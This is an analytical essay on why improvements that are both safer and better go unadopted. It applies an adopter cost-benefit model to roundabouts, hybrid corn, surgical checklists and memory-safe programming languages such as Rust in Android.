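# Why safety improvements that also raise performance often go unadopted

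## What it means for an improvement to be both safer and better

A modern roundabout is a small circular intersection where arriving drivers yield to those already in the circle. *Roundabouts*, Hu's research summary for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that American intersections had 72–80% fewer injury crashes, and usually shorter waits, after changing from signals or stop signs to roundabouts. Yet *FHWA Research and Technology Evaluation*, Badgley, Condon and colleagues' 2018 review of federal work on roundabouts, reports only about 3,200 in the United States, which built its first in 1990. France had an estimated 30,000.

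A dominant improvement is a change that, once in place, gives more safety and more performance than what it replaces. Performance means whatever people already wanted from the old method, such as traffic flow, speed of work or output. Most arguments about safety concern trade-offs, where somebody has to give up money or time to have fewer accidents. A dominant improvement requires no such sacrifice once it is running, yet many organisations adopt it decades late, only on paper, or never. This has happened in surgery, software, railways and cars, and AI developers now face the same choice about whether to adopt methods that make a model both safer and more capable.

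Whether a change is dominant, meaning both safer and better, depends on the setting. Two-lane roundabouts have a weaker record than single-lane ones, and some studies that Hu cites found more crashes after conversion. At two intersections near Bellingham, Washington, two-lane roundabouts shortened waits on the minor roads but raised total delay by 12% and 22%, because traffic on the main road now had to slow down. In a question-and-answer sheet, the Texas transportation department (TxDOT, 2025) advises that signals suit most high-volume intersections better because those intersections need more than two lanes. An engineer who keeps the signals at such an intersection has not rejected a dominant improvement.

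### The adopter's condition

Even where a change does dominate, switching to it can lose money. Dominance compares two finished states, the old method running and the new method running. The adopter, meaning the organisation that decides whether to make the change and pays for it, has to get from one to the other. A simple condition for when it gains by doing so is:

**B + sH − K − T > 0**

B is the present value of the performance gain, meaning the sum of each future year's gain, discounted for the wait. H is the present value of the harm the change avoids, whoever would have suffered it. The fraction s is the share of that harm the adopter would have borne itself, through its own injuries, repairs, lawsuits or lost customers. K is the one-time cost of switching to the new method, and T is the output lost during the transition.

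Suppose B is 40, H is 200, s is 0.1, K is 50 and T is 20, in any unit of money.

| | Adopter's account | Society's account |
|---|---|---|
| Performance gain | +40 | +40 |
| Harm avoided | +20 | +200 |
| Switching cost | −50 | −50 |
| Output lost in transition | −20 | −20 |
| Total | −10 | +170 |

Once installed, the change improves both safety and performance. Society would gain 170 from it, but the adopter would lose 10, so the adopter is right not to make the change if it counts only its own costs and benefits. The difference of 180 is the harm to other people that the change would prevent. Economists call this an externality, which is a cost or benefit to someone other than the one who decides.

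The example also shows how little the safety gain counts in the adopter's decision. The adopter gains only one unit from ten more units of avoided harm, but gains ten from ten more units of performance. To break even, this adopter would need H to rise by half, to 300, or B to rise by just a quarter, to 50. When a safer method does spread without outside pressure, better performance may well be the reason.

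The net gain also depends on the adopter's patience. A gain of 4 a year forever has a present value of 40 to an adopter that discounts the future at 10% a year, and 80 to one that discounts at 5%. If the avoided harm is also spread evenly over time, the more patient adopter values B at 80 and H at 400, and has a net gain of 50 from the same project.

For decades, economists have studied a close parallel in energy-saving equipment, such as insulation and efficient motors, that seems to pay for itself but sells poorly. In *Assessing the Energy-Efficiency Gap*, Gerarden, Newell and Stavins (2015) distinguish the "energy paradox", the failure to adopt what would be profitable for the adopter, from the "energy-efficiency gap", the failure to adopt what would benefit society. The worked example has a gap but no paradox. Better information can help close the gap when adopters are overlooking a profit,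 but not when they have correctly concluded that adoption would be a loss. There may be more than two puzzles to distinguish, since Jaffe and Stavins (1994), in *The Energy-Efficiency Gap*, identified five notions of the optimum against which a shortfall could be measured.

### Where the condition can fail

The gains may be smaller than reported. Gerarden and colleagues list several ways an analyst can create an apparent paradox: understating the costs of adoption, overlooking drawbacks of the product, using the wrong discount rate, or relying on an average that hides differences among adopters. For example, suppose B averages 40 but is 70 for half the adopters and 10 for the rest. With the other numbers unchanged, the first half gains 20 by switching. The second half would lose 40, so those adopters calculate correctly and do not switch.

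Sometimes the gains are real but switching is expensive. K grows with the installed base, the existing stock of equipment, code or habits built around the old method. For example, Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that a safer programming language also sped up development on Google's Android system, but that result concerns new code and does not show what rewriting the old code would cost. On T, Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2012), in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*, treat the profit forgone on lost or delayed sales as a cost of adoption. They use it to explain why a monopoly may innovate less than a competitive industry, since a firm that earns more on each unit loses more from the same disruption.

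B may also depend on what other organisations do. Suppose it is 10 for an organisation that switches alone and 80 for each organisation if they all switch. An organisation then loses 40 by switching alone but gains 30 if all of them switch, which makes this a coordination failure.

The share s can be small because victims are strangers, or because customers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one and so will not pay extra for safety. Law can raise or lower s. In the worked example the adopter breaks even when s reaches 0.15, so a modest extension of liability would make adoption worthwhile, while a rule that shielded the adopter from claims would push s further below that point.

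Finally, the people in an organisation who must do the work of a change may not be the ones who benefit from it. This is called a split incentive. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* (2015) describes Pakistani soccer-ball factories where piece-rate workers resisted a cutting tool that would have lowered their employers' costs.

Roundabouts show several of these at once, though they don't quite fit the formula. A road authority pays for construction, but drivers get most of the performance and safety gains. The authority benefits largely through public opinion, which improves late. In six communities that Hu describes, only 31–36% of drivers supported the roundabouts before construction, but support averaged about 70% more than a year afterwards. An official therefore has to decide while support is still low. This is consistent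 with Badgley and colleagues, who name negative public attitudes and high initial cost as the remaining barriers in the United States.

### Refusal, delay and nominal adoption

"Unadopted" can describe three different outcomes, and they call for different explanations.

Refusal means keeping the old method, whether or not the adopter has considered the change. A 2005 study that Hu summarises looked at ten urban intersections that suited roundabouts, but where the authorities had installed new signals or rebuilt existing ones. Roundabouts would have cut delays there by an estimated 62–74%.

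Delay means that the adopter switches, but later than the gains seem to warrant. The condition above compares switching now with never switching, but a real adopter can also wait. If K is 50 today but will fall to 30 once others have worked out the method, the adopter in the example turns a loss of 10 into a gain of 10 by waiting. Gerarden and colleagues include this "option value" among the reasons why slow adoption may be less paradoxical than it looks. Such waiting is sensible for each adopter, but the old method continues to injure people in the meantime. And if everyone waits for someone else to work out the method, K may not fall at all.

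Nominal adoption is adoption that is recorded or reported but not carried out in daily practice. It would arise in the worked example if refusing carried a fine of 20, but inspectors checked only records, which cost 5 to keep. Refusal would then cost the adopter 20, real adoption 10, and the paperwork alone 5, so the adopter would file only the paperwork. Society would receive none of the 170, though official statistics would show a success.

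A firm can also adopt a technique partially. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, a review of research on how new techniques spread, distinguishes the date when a firm first uses a technique from the rate at which it then replaces older methods with it. Firms differ greatly in that rate, and late starters tend to catch up. Unlike a nominal adopter, a firm that has converted a tenth of its plant gets roughly a tenth of the gain, but a survey whose only question is "Do you use it?" would count both as users.

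### How long ordinary innovations take

Judging whether an improvement has stalled requires knowing how fast profitable changes normally spread. The classic measurement of this speed is for hybrid corn, seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred lines. Hybrid corn is a good baseline because most of the gain went to the farmers who planted it. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, put the increase in harvest at 15–20%. Farmers could try the seed on a small part of the farm first, and almost none planted their whole corn acreage with hybrids at the first attempt.

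In nearly every region the share of acreage under hybrid seed followed an S-shaped curve: slow at first, fastest around the midpoint, slow again near the end. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, his doctoral dissertation, fitted the logistic function to the records of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. With C for the ceiling, the share P at time t is

P = C / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where b sets the speed and a places the curve on the calendar. When b is 1 and the ceiling is 100%, use climbs from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% in successive years, so the main part of the change takes four years. When b is 0.5 it takes eight. Iowa was among the fast places, going from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Differences in what farmers stood to gain, measured by yields and by corn acres per farm, accounted for between 57% and 69% of the variation in speed, depending on the version of the analysis.

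Hybrids took much longer to spread across the whole country, rising from about 0.1% of American corn acreage in 1933 to 96.3% in 1960, according to *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption* (Sutch, 2011). Much of that lag was not due to farmers' reluctance. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, use levelled off at 30–60% because the seed was not profitable on the poorer land.

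Adoption is similarly slow in industry. Mansfield reports that it generally took more than ten years from first commercial use for all the major American firms in coal, steel, railroads and brewing to begin using a sample of important new techniques. A sound innovation may therefore need four to eight years to spread through a locality where a suitable version is on sale, a decade or more to reach every large firm in an industry, and a quarter of a century to cover a country. Patchy uptake over three or four years is unsurprising on these timescales.

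Griliches predicted from his data that where farmers seemed to be passing up a profit, closer study would show that the change had been less profitable than it appeared. Sutch later made a similar case about hybrid corn itself. He argues that hybrids had no clear economic advantage when farmers planted in 1936, and that the sources behind the 15–20% figure date from 1940 or later. On his account, the early adopters were responding to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the largest hybrid seed company. The drought of 1936 then showed that one experimental variety withstood dry weather, and the sales that followed paid for research into better seed. If Sutch is right, the farmers who held back in the early 1930s were not slow, because hybrids did not yet offer the supposed gain. That makes corn weaker evidence of how quickly people recognise an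 improvement, though the later part of the adoption curve still shows how fast a plainly profitable change can spread.

Thirty-two years after the first American roundabout, Streetsblog (2022), an American transport news site, gave an estimate of 8,800 roundabouts in the United States, and an opinion article on the same site, Streetsblog (2022), gave an estimate of 300,000 traffic signals. That is about three roundabouts for every hundred signals. After the same length of time, hybrid corn had long since taken nearly all the acreage open to it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because farmers buy seed every year, while a traffic signal lasts about ten years and many sites with signals do not suit a roundabout. A farmer can also see a better yield in a single harvest, whereas a town with a few injury crashes a year at one corner may need several years to be confident that the number has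 fallen. Even so, American adoption looks slow, and France's larger total suggests that the technology itself did not hold it back.

### The selection problem

People write more about improvements that stalled than about those adopted quickly, because a delay makes a story, while an improvement adopted quickly becomes normal practice and leaves little argument to study. Suppose that organisations promptly adopted 90 out of 100 improvements that were both safer and better and stalled on the other 10, and that historians later wrote about all 10 that stalled but only 5 of the rest. A reader of those histories would conclude that two-thirds of such improvements stall, when the true figure is one in ten.

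The cases used for comparison have the opposite bias, toward successes. Griliches picked hybrid corn as a "single, major, well defined, and reasonably well recorded development", meaning a success with good statistics. Mansfield measured how long it took for all the major firms to begin using a technique, which is possible only for techniques that all of them did begin to use. Comparing famous failures with famous successes will exaggerate the difference between them.

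Case histories can still show how a particular improvement stalled and whether a proposed reason fits the dates and the money, but not how often improvements stall. Measuring that would require a list of improvements drawn up before anyone knew whether they would be adopted, and such lists are rare. Even for roundabouts, adoption figures exist largely because a consulting firm, Kittelson & Associates, kept an inventory. Badgley and colleagues urged the highway agency to start collecting such data in the first years of a new technology.

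## Whether the measured gain survives ordinary use: surgical checklists

An organisation may pass over an improvement because it is less effective than its promoters believe. The performance gain B and the avoided harm H would then be smaller in use than estimated, and the organisation's decision not to adopt it would not be a mistake.

*Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) reports a field experiment with about 30,000 Michigan households on a government programme that insulates the homes of low-income families. The researchers encouraged a random group of households to apply, then compared energy use. Engineering models had rated the work as profitable, but they predicted more than three times the actual savings, and the work cost about twice as much as it saved. The insulation was free to the families, but applying took time and paperwork, and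 most of the encouraged families never completed an application. Anyone relying on the models would have overestimated threefold the savings those families gave up.

Adoption is easier to verify for insulation than for a working practice, because an inspector can see whether insulation is in the wall. Hospitals can record a procedure as done when staff skipped it, so a disappointing result may mean that the practice was weak or that few people carried it out. Researchers have argued since 2014 about which explanation applies to surgical checklists.

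### Nineteen items and three pauses

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. At the "sign in", before anaesthesia, at least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the procedure, the marked site and consent. They also check for allergies and breathing risks, and make sure the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. At the "time out", just before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role. The team confirms the patient and procedure again, talks through what could go wrong, and checks that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. At the "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms aloud that no needles, sponges or instruments are missing and that any specimens are labelled correctly, and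 the team discusses the patient's recovery.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tried the checklist at eight hospitals, four in rich countries and four in poorer ones. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then followed 3,955 more patients. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication from 11% to 7%.

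Complications are expensive, so the checklist seemed likely to save hospitals money as well as help patients, at least where hospitals do not profit from treating complications. *Adopting a surgical safety checklist could save money* (2010), a modelling study, estimates that an American hospital with a major complication rate of at least 3% saves money once the checklist has prevented five complications. Fierce Healthcare's *Checklist could save hospitals thousands* gives the assumed costs as $12,635 to introduce the checklist and $11 per use, so a hospital with 4,000 operations a year would spend about $57,000 in the first year. At a 3% complication rate, that hospital would have 120 complications a year and would need to prevent only about 4% of them to save money.

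Health authorities acted quickly. According to *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks, and from July 2010 Ontario made hospitals publish how often they used the checklist. By contrast, the industrial firms Mansfield studied had generally needed more than ten years to take up a new technique.

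The 2009 results already gave reasons for caution. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals that year could have contributed. The hospitals also improved in different ways. At one of the poorer ones, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. The share of patients there who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, so the cause seems fairly clear. At one of the rich hospitals, however, 94% of patients received all six of the safety measures that Haynes and colleagues tracked, both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps the introductions and briefings helped in ways that the six measures missed, or perhaps something other than the checklist was responsible. Across the four rich hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change small enough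 to be chance.

### The Ontario result

The same Ontario team studied 101 hospitals in *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The risk of death, adjusted for differences among patients, went from 0.71% to 0.65% (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). Because deaths were rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two risks, so the best estimate is a 9% fall, and the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. Complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82% (odds ratio 0.97, interval 0.90 to 1.03).

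A 9% fall in deaths would be well worth having. It would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the operations in the second period, and at $11 per use of the checklist, each avoided death would cost about $18,000. The Hospitalist's medical news report *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* treated the result as a plain failure, but even with so many operations, the study was too small to settle whether the fall was real. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 14%. It would have needed about 2.4 times as many operations to have the same chance of detecting a 9% fall.

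The data rule out a halving of deaths in Ontario, and even the one-third fall estimated for the rich hospitals in 2009, though that estimate was very uncertain. Ontario may have had less room to improve. AHRQ PSNet's *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a summary on an American patient-safety site, notes that the province's rates before the checklist were comparable to those earlier studies had found after it. Urbach and colleagues add that hospital accreditors had long required several of the checklist's items, and that oxygen monitoring had been standard in North America for decades. They also doubt that a checklist could halve deaths, since earlier research had judged far fewer than half of surgical deaths avoidable even with perfect care.

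### Whether the teams used it

Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health replied in an editorial that the Ontario checklist had probably failed because "it was not actually used", according to The Hospitalist's summary. In the first half of 2013, nearly all of Ontario's 97 large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% use, and the lowest reported 91.6%. But a nurse working in the same operating room often decided whether the team had completed the checklist. Hospitals in Alberta also reported nearly 100% use, according to *Safe surgery checklists*, an article on the Canadian health-policy site Healthy Debate. When auditors watched operations in those hospitals, they found that teams had completed the checklist properly in 41% of them.

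Leape cited two other measurements. A Dutch study found full compliance in 39% of operations, and a British one found 55% compliance before surgery and 9% after it. The British figures seem to come from *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), whose observers watched 294 operations. Teams attempted the time out in 257 of them (87%), and the 55% appears to be the share of those attempts that covered every item. So most of these patients got a pause before the first cut, even if it was often incomplete, but teams usually skipped the sign out after surgery.

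Could low use explain the Ontario result? Suppose that the checklist cuts deaths by a fraction *e* when a team uses it and has no effect otherwise, and that teams use it in a fraction *c* of operations, regardless of how ill the patient is. Deaths across all operations then fall by *c* × *e*. The 2009 results amount to a fall of 47% in deaths and 36% in complications. Applying those to different levels of use gives:

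| Share of operations with real use | Expected fall in deaths | Expected fall in complications |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47% | 36% |
| 55% | 26% | 20% |
| 39% | 18% | 14% |
| 25% | 12% | 9% |
| 9% | 4% | 3% |
| *Ontario, best estimate* | *9%* | *3%* |
| *Ontario, largest fall inside the interval* | *20%* | *10%* |

If Ontario's teams had used the checklist as often as the Dutch teams did, and it had worked as well as in the 2009 study, deaths would have fallen by 18%, which is just within Ontario's interval. Low use is a less plausible explanation for the result on complications. For complications to fall by no more than 10%, teams would have to have actually used the checklist in about 27% of operations or fewer, or about a third if we start from the smaller gains at the rich hospitals. Patients whose teams did half of the checklist presumably get some of the benefit too, so the required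 figure would be even lower.

Leape's explanation therefore works only if Ontario's teams used the checklist less than the teams observed in Alberta and the Netherlands, or if the province's records missed many complications. Healthy Debate reports that critics of the study, among them Atul Gawande, who co-wrote the 2009 paper, doubted that its data source measured complications reliably. Ontario's complication rate of 3.9% was well under half the 10.3% rate at the rich hospitals in the 2009 paper before they introduced the checklist. Ontario's operations may have been less risky, but undercounting is also plausible.

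Leape also thought that three months was too short a time to see an effect. Yet Haynes and colleagues began collecting data in the first week of use and, at five of their eight hospitals, finished in less than three months. The amount of help the hospitals had may explain the difference. Each of the 2009 hospitals had a local project leader and a full-time data collector, and the main investigators visited every site. *Practical challenges of introducing WHO surgical checklist*, an account from a British pilot hospital, reports that use fell when the research team stopped attending every operation, and fell again within a month of the study's end. If a hospital needs someone in the room to keep the checklist in use, the cost could be well above $11 a use.

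Partial use can also make a checklist look better than it is. Urbach and colleagues cite evidence that teams most often skip it for the patients most likely to die, such as those who need emergency surgery. Suppose that a tenth of patients are emergencies with a 6% risk of death and the rest have a 0.5% risk, so that 1.05% die overall. If teams use the checklist for every routine patient and no emergencies, a study that counts only patients with completed checklists will find a death rate of 0.5%, so deaths will appear to have roughly halved even if the checklist does nothing. This objection applies to some later studies but not to the 2009 study, which counted every eligible patient in the study rooms.

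### Trials with a comparison group

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues dealt with several of these problems in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* by running a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the treatment, but in random order. Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist three to four weeks apart, so for much of the trial some were using it while others waited. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where the team used all three parts of the checklist. The rate was 12.4% across all operations after the switch, including the 27% in which the team skipped some or all of it. The average hospital stay shortened from 7.8 to 7.0 days, and operations took no longer. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could have been chance.

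These are the best results for the checklist in well-equipped hospitals. Oddly, the two complication rates imply that only about 15% of patients had complications when the team used the checklist partly or not at all, compared with 19.9% originally. Either a partial checklist helps, or some of the fall had another cause. A change in the mix of patients does not seem to be that cause, since adjusting for it made little difference. The analysis probably understates the uncertainty, because there were only five groups and Haugen and colleagues did not account for the similarity of patients within a group. If one specialty improved for an unrelated reason, their calculation would count each of its patients as separate evidence.

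Some evidence from a comparison group also supports SURPASS, a longer Dutch checklist that covers care before, during and after the operation. Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Success for the Safe Surgery Checklist* (2017) reports that complications fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients with SURPASS but did not change at comparable hospitals without it. Together with the Norwegian results, this makes it hard to believe that surgical checklists have no effect.

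A much larger trial tested what happens when staff do change their practice. It used WHO's separate checklist for childbirth, which has 28 practices. *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of this trial, called BetterBirth, which randomised 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh in 60 matched pairs. One facility in each pair received the checklist and eight months of coaching, with an average of 42 day-long visits, while the other carried on as before. After two months, observers at 15 of the pairs found that staff carried out 73% of 18 essential practices at the coached facilities and 42% at the others. But across some 157,000 births, the baby died, or the mother died or fell seriously ill, within a week in 15.1% of births at the coached facilities and 15.3% at the others.

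Observers saw staff change what they did, so nominal adoption cannot explain this result. Semrau and colleagues suggest several reasons why the change did not help. The programme supplied no drugs, equipment or clinical training. Even with coaching, hand hygiene reached only 35%. Staff measured blood pressure more often but gave no more magnesium sulfate, a drug that prevents seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure. The programme may also have had a modest benefit that the trial missed. The relative risk was 0.99, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.18, which includes the 15% reduction the trial was designed to detect.

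*Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, a later analysis of 3,274 observed births from the same trial, found that the odds of the baby's dying were 18% lower for each additional practice that staff performed. This was probably because staff managed more of the practices at births that were already going well. If each practice had itself lowered the odds by 18%, the five or six extra practices per birth at the coached facilities would have cut the odds of death by about two-thirds, and so large a trial would almost certainly have detected that. *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes* (Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that where coaching was more frequent, staff performed more of the practices but outcomes were no better.

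The new habits also faded after the coaching ended. Four months later, staff were using the checklist at admission in 17% of births, down from 57%, and were carrying out 62% of the practices.

### Intensive care in Michigan and England

In intensive care units, by contrast, the practices worked but a programme to promote them seems to have added little. The Keystone project in Michigan aimed to prevent bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, tubes that doctors insert into a large vein. It promoted five practices: cleaning hands, disinfecting the skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile coverings, inserting the catheter preferably under the collarbone, and promptly removing catheters that patients no longer need. *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006) reports that the mean infection rate at 103 units fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per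 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months, while the median fell from 2.7 to 0. The gap between the starting mean and median indicates that some units had very high rates, and that the typical unit had much less to gain than the fall in the mean suggests. AHRQ PSNet's *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (2011) reports that the lower rates persisted 18 months after participation.

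England then ran its own version, Matching Michigan, from 2009 to 2011. Adult units finished with 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same rate as Michigan's. Because the units joined in stages, those already in the programme could be compared with those still waiting, which Keystone's original design had not allowed. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) report in *Explaining Matching Michigan* that both groups were improving equally fast. Infections that began outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were also falling at the same rate.

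To find out why, Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were taking part. The programme had transformed one of the 17, boosted existing efforts in five and changed little in the other 11. The recommended practices had been government policy since 2007, and staff were mostly following them already, even at the two units that were not taking part. Only two of the 17 consistently used a checklist during insertion, as the programme intended. The English units followed most of the recommended practices without the checklist, which is almost the reverse of what auditors found in Alberta. A researcher who measured only checklist use would have recorded a failure to adopt, although patients were getting most of the benefit.

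Keystone may still have had an effect despite the English result. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a later randomised trial in which hospitals that used the Keystone programme improved faster than the general trend. They think the way each country ran its programme also mattered. Michigan's units met regularly and came to see infections as a shared problem that they could solve, whereas many English staff saw the programme as another order from central government. A high starting rate does not guarantee success either. In *Multistate programme to reduce catheter-associated infections in intensive care units*, Meddings, Greene and colleagues (2020) report that a programme targeting American units with elevated rates produced no statistically significant reduction in the first two groups to take part.

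Some of the uncertainty comes from how infections were counted. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a report on surveillance from 2017 to 2023, notes that English units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections during Matching Michigan. England set up a national surveillance system in response.

### Separating weak effects from low use

Outcome figures alone cannot distinguish a weak improvement from a rarely used one, because they measure only the product of use and effect, *c* × *e*. Ontario's 9% fall in deaths could come from a checklist that nearly halves deaths but that teams use in one operation out of five, or from one that teams always use and that cuts deaths by 9%. If use is low, hospitals need training and observation, but if the checklist is weak, more enforcement will mostly waste their staff's time.

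Incomplete use and a smaller benefit from the checklist itself probably both contributed to Ontario's result. Observers elsewhere have repeatedly found much less use than hospitals report, so Ontario's 99% is probably too high. But non-use alone could explain the complication figures only if it were extreme, and many of the checklist's items were already routine. The checklist probably does improve safety in hospitals like these, but by less than the 2009 results implied. A smaller benefit would also help explain the half-hearted use. Based on the American cost figures, a hospital with 4,000 operations and Ontario's complication rate would break even if complications fell by about 3%, which is the best estimate of the reduction in Ontario. A hospital that considered only its own budget would therefore have little reason to push for fuller use.

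A better test would be to increase actual use at hospitals that already have the checklist and see whether outcomes improve. Alberta came close to doing this. After finding the 41% figure, its health service repeated the audits every month and sent each hospital its results, and by 2014 audited use was above 90%. If the checklist were as effective as the 2009 study suggested, that increase should have cut deaths by more than a quarter. Healthy Debate found no published figures on outcomes at the time. It reports that the Calgary area had four operations on the wrong part of the body in each of three successive years, and none after introducing the checklist in 2011. That change is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the count comes from one of the programme's leaders, and the repeated errors may well have prompted other precautions.

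Surgeons cannot easily tell from experience whether the checklist saves lives. If the Ontario fall in deaths was real, the checklist prevents about one death in every 1,700 operations. A surgeon who does 300 operations a year would avoid one death every five or six years, and would not know which patient it was. Alberta's auditors tried to make the benefit easier to see by recording "good catches", such as a drug allergy that the team had missed until the checklist prompted them to ask.

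## The cost of switching: memory-safe programming languages

The size of the benefit is less in doubt for memory-safe programming languages than for surgical checklists. Most of the difficulty in adopting them comes from K, the one-time cost of switching, and T, the output lost during the change.

Memory safety guarantees that a program cannot read or write memory it should not touch. Most operating systems and web browsers are written in C and C++, which do not provide this guarantee. Memory errors have accounted for around two-thirds of the critical vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in every major system of this kind for over twenty years, according to *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin et al., 2025), a Cambridge report with co-authors at Google, Microsoft and Arm.

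Memory-safe languages such as Java and Python have existed for decades, but they run too slowly or use too much memory for the innermost parts of an operating system. According to Watson and colleagues, Rust became a workable alternative for this code in roughly the past ten years. Before that, engineers who chose C for such work had no safer option that performed as well.

### Two kinds of memory error

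Suppose a C program reserves eight bytes for a username, and the next byte in memory records whether the user is an administrator, with 0 meaning no. The program copies in whatever the user types without checking its length. If the user types nine letters, the ninth overwrites the 0, and the program now treats this person as an administrator. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. More elaborate versions let an attacker run their own code on the machine.

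Rust checks the position of such a write while the program runs and stops the program if the position is outside the reserved space. The crash is a nuisance, but the attacker does not gain administrator access.

Rust's ownership rules deal with a different error, use-after-free, in which a program goes on using memory that it has already given up. The compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, enforces these rules before the program ever runs. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, either many at a time to read it or one at a time to change it, and no loan may outlast the owner. These four lines break the rules:

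```rust
let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
```

The first line makes a list, the second borrows its first item, and the third adds an item. If the list has outgrown its space, the program has to move it elsewhere and free the old memory, so the fourth line could read memory that no longer belongs to the list. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program, which may pass its tests if the list doesn't move. Rust's compiler rejects it because the third line changes the list while its first item is still borrowed.

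Programmers can step outside some of these checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for controlling hardware or calling C code.

### Google's figures for Android

Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019. By 2025 its own developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++, so there was enough of both to compare. Vander Stoep sorted their changes into four size groups and compared Rust with C++ within each group. Many of the developers worked in both languages.

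| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before reviewers accept a change | about 20% fewer |
| Time in review | about 25% less |
| Rollbacks of medium and large changes | about four times rarer |
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines | 0.2, against roughly 1,000 for C and C++ |

Rolling back a change means withdrawing it because it caused problems. Vander Stoep considers the lower rollback rate a bigger gain than the faster reviews, because one rollback can delay other teams and lead to a formal investigation.

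Teams chose what to write in Rust, so they may have picked self-contained components that would have given less trouble in any language. Changes of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. The overlap between the two groups of developers makes the comparison fairer, but Vander Stoep does not report how the same people did in each language. Early users of a new language may also be unusually keen or skilled. But if that were the main reason for the good results, Rust's rollback rate should have risen as more developers adopted it, and it kept falling. Watson and colleagues report that engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found their new Rust proxy more reliable and more efficient than the system it replaced. Rust probably speeds up development, but the Android figures cannot show exactly by how much.

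The figure of 0.2 bugs per million lines is based on one bug in about five million lines, a buffer overflow that Google fixed before release. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate therefore extends to about 1.1 per million lines. Even that upper limit is about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

Undiscovered bugs are a bigger worry, because much of the Rust code dates from 2023 or later, while people have been searching the C and C++ code for far longer. If vulnerabilities go unfound for 2.5 years on average, which is Google's working figure, about 45% of those in two-year-old code are still hidden. Doubling the Rust rate to allow for this would still leave it far below the C and C++ rate.

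Unsafe blocks do not seem to weaken Rust's safety much either. They make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines. If vulnerabilities were as common there as in C and C++ code, those lines alone would contain about 200, and Google has found one.

### Why C and C++ persist

Organisations keep using C and C++ mainly because they already have so much code written in them. Watson and colleagues say several billion lines are in use, and cite an estimate that rewriting a billion lines would cost about $1 trillion. At that rate of $1,000 a line, a firm with ten million lines would face a bill of $10 billion. The estimate comes from a presentation slide by DARPA, the American defence research agency, and may be much too high for ordinary commercial software. But even at a hundredth of the price, the firm would pay $100 million for a program that does the same job as the old one.

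Watson and colleagues give more weight to the opportunity cost. Engineers rewriting old code are not building new features, and customers mostly ask for features. This opportunity cost is the T in the adopter's condition. The firm bears it immediately, whereas much of the harm from a vulnerability comes later and falls on other people.

Training programmers adds to the cost of switching. Adobe's *Memory safety and C++ successors*, a survey from about 2023 of the options for companies with large C++ programs, warns that experienced C++ programmers can find Rust's ownership rules daunting. Google's data suggest that the benefit also takes time to appear. Rust's advantage in review time grew markedly between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep guesses that the Android team had become more expert. A manager who judged Rust after a one-year trial might have seen much less of the gain.

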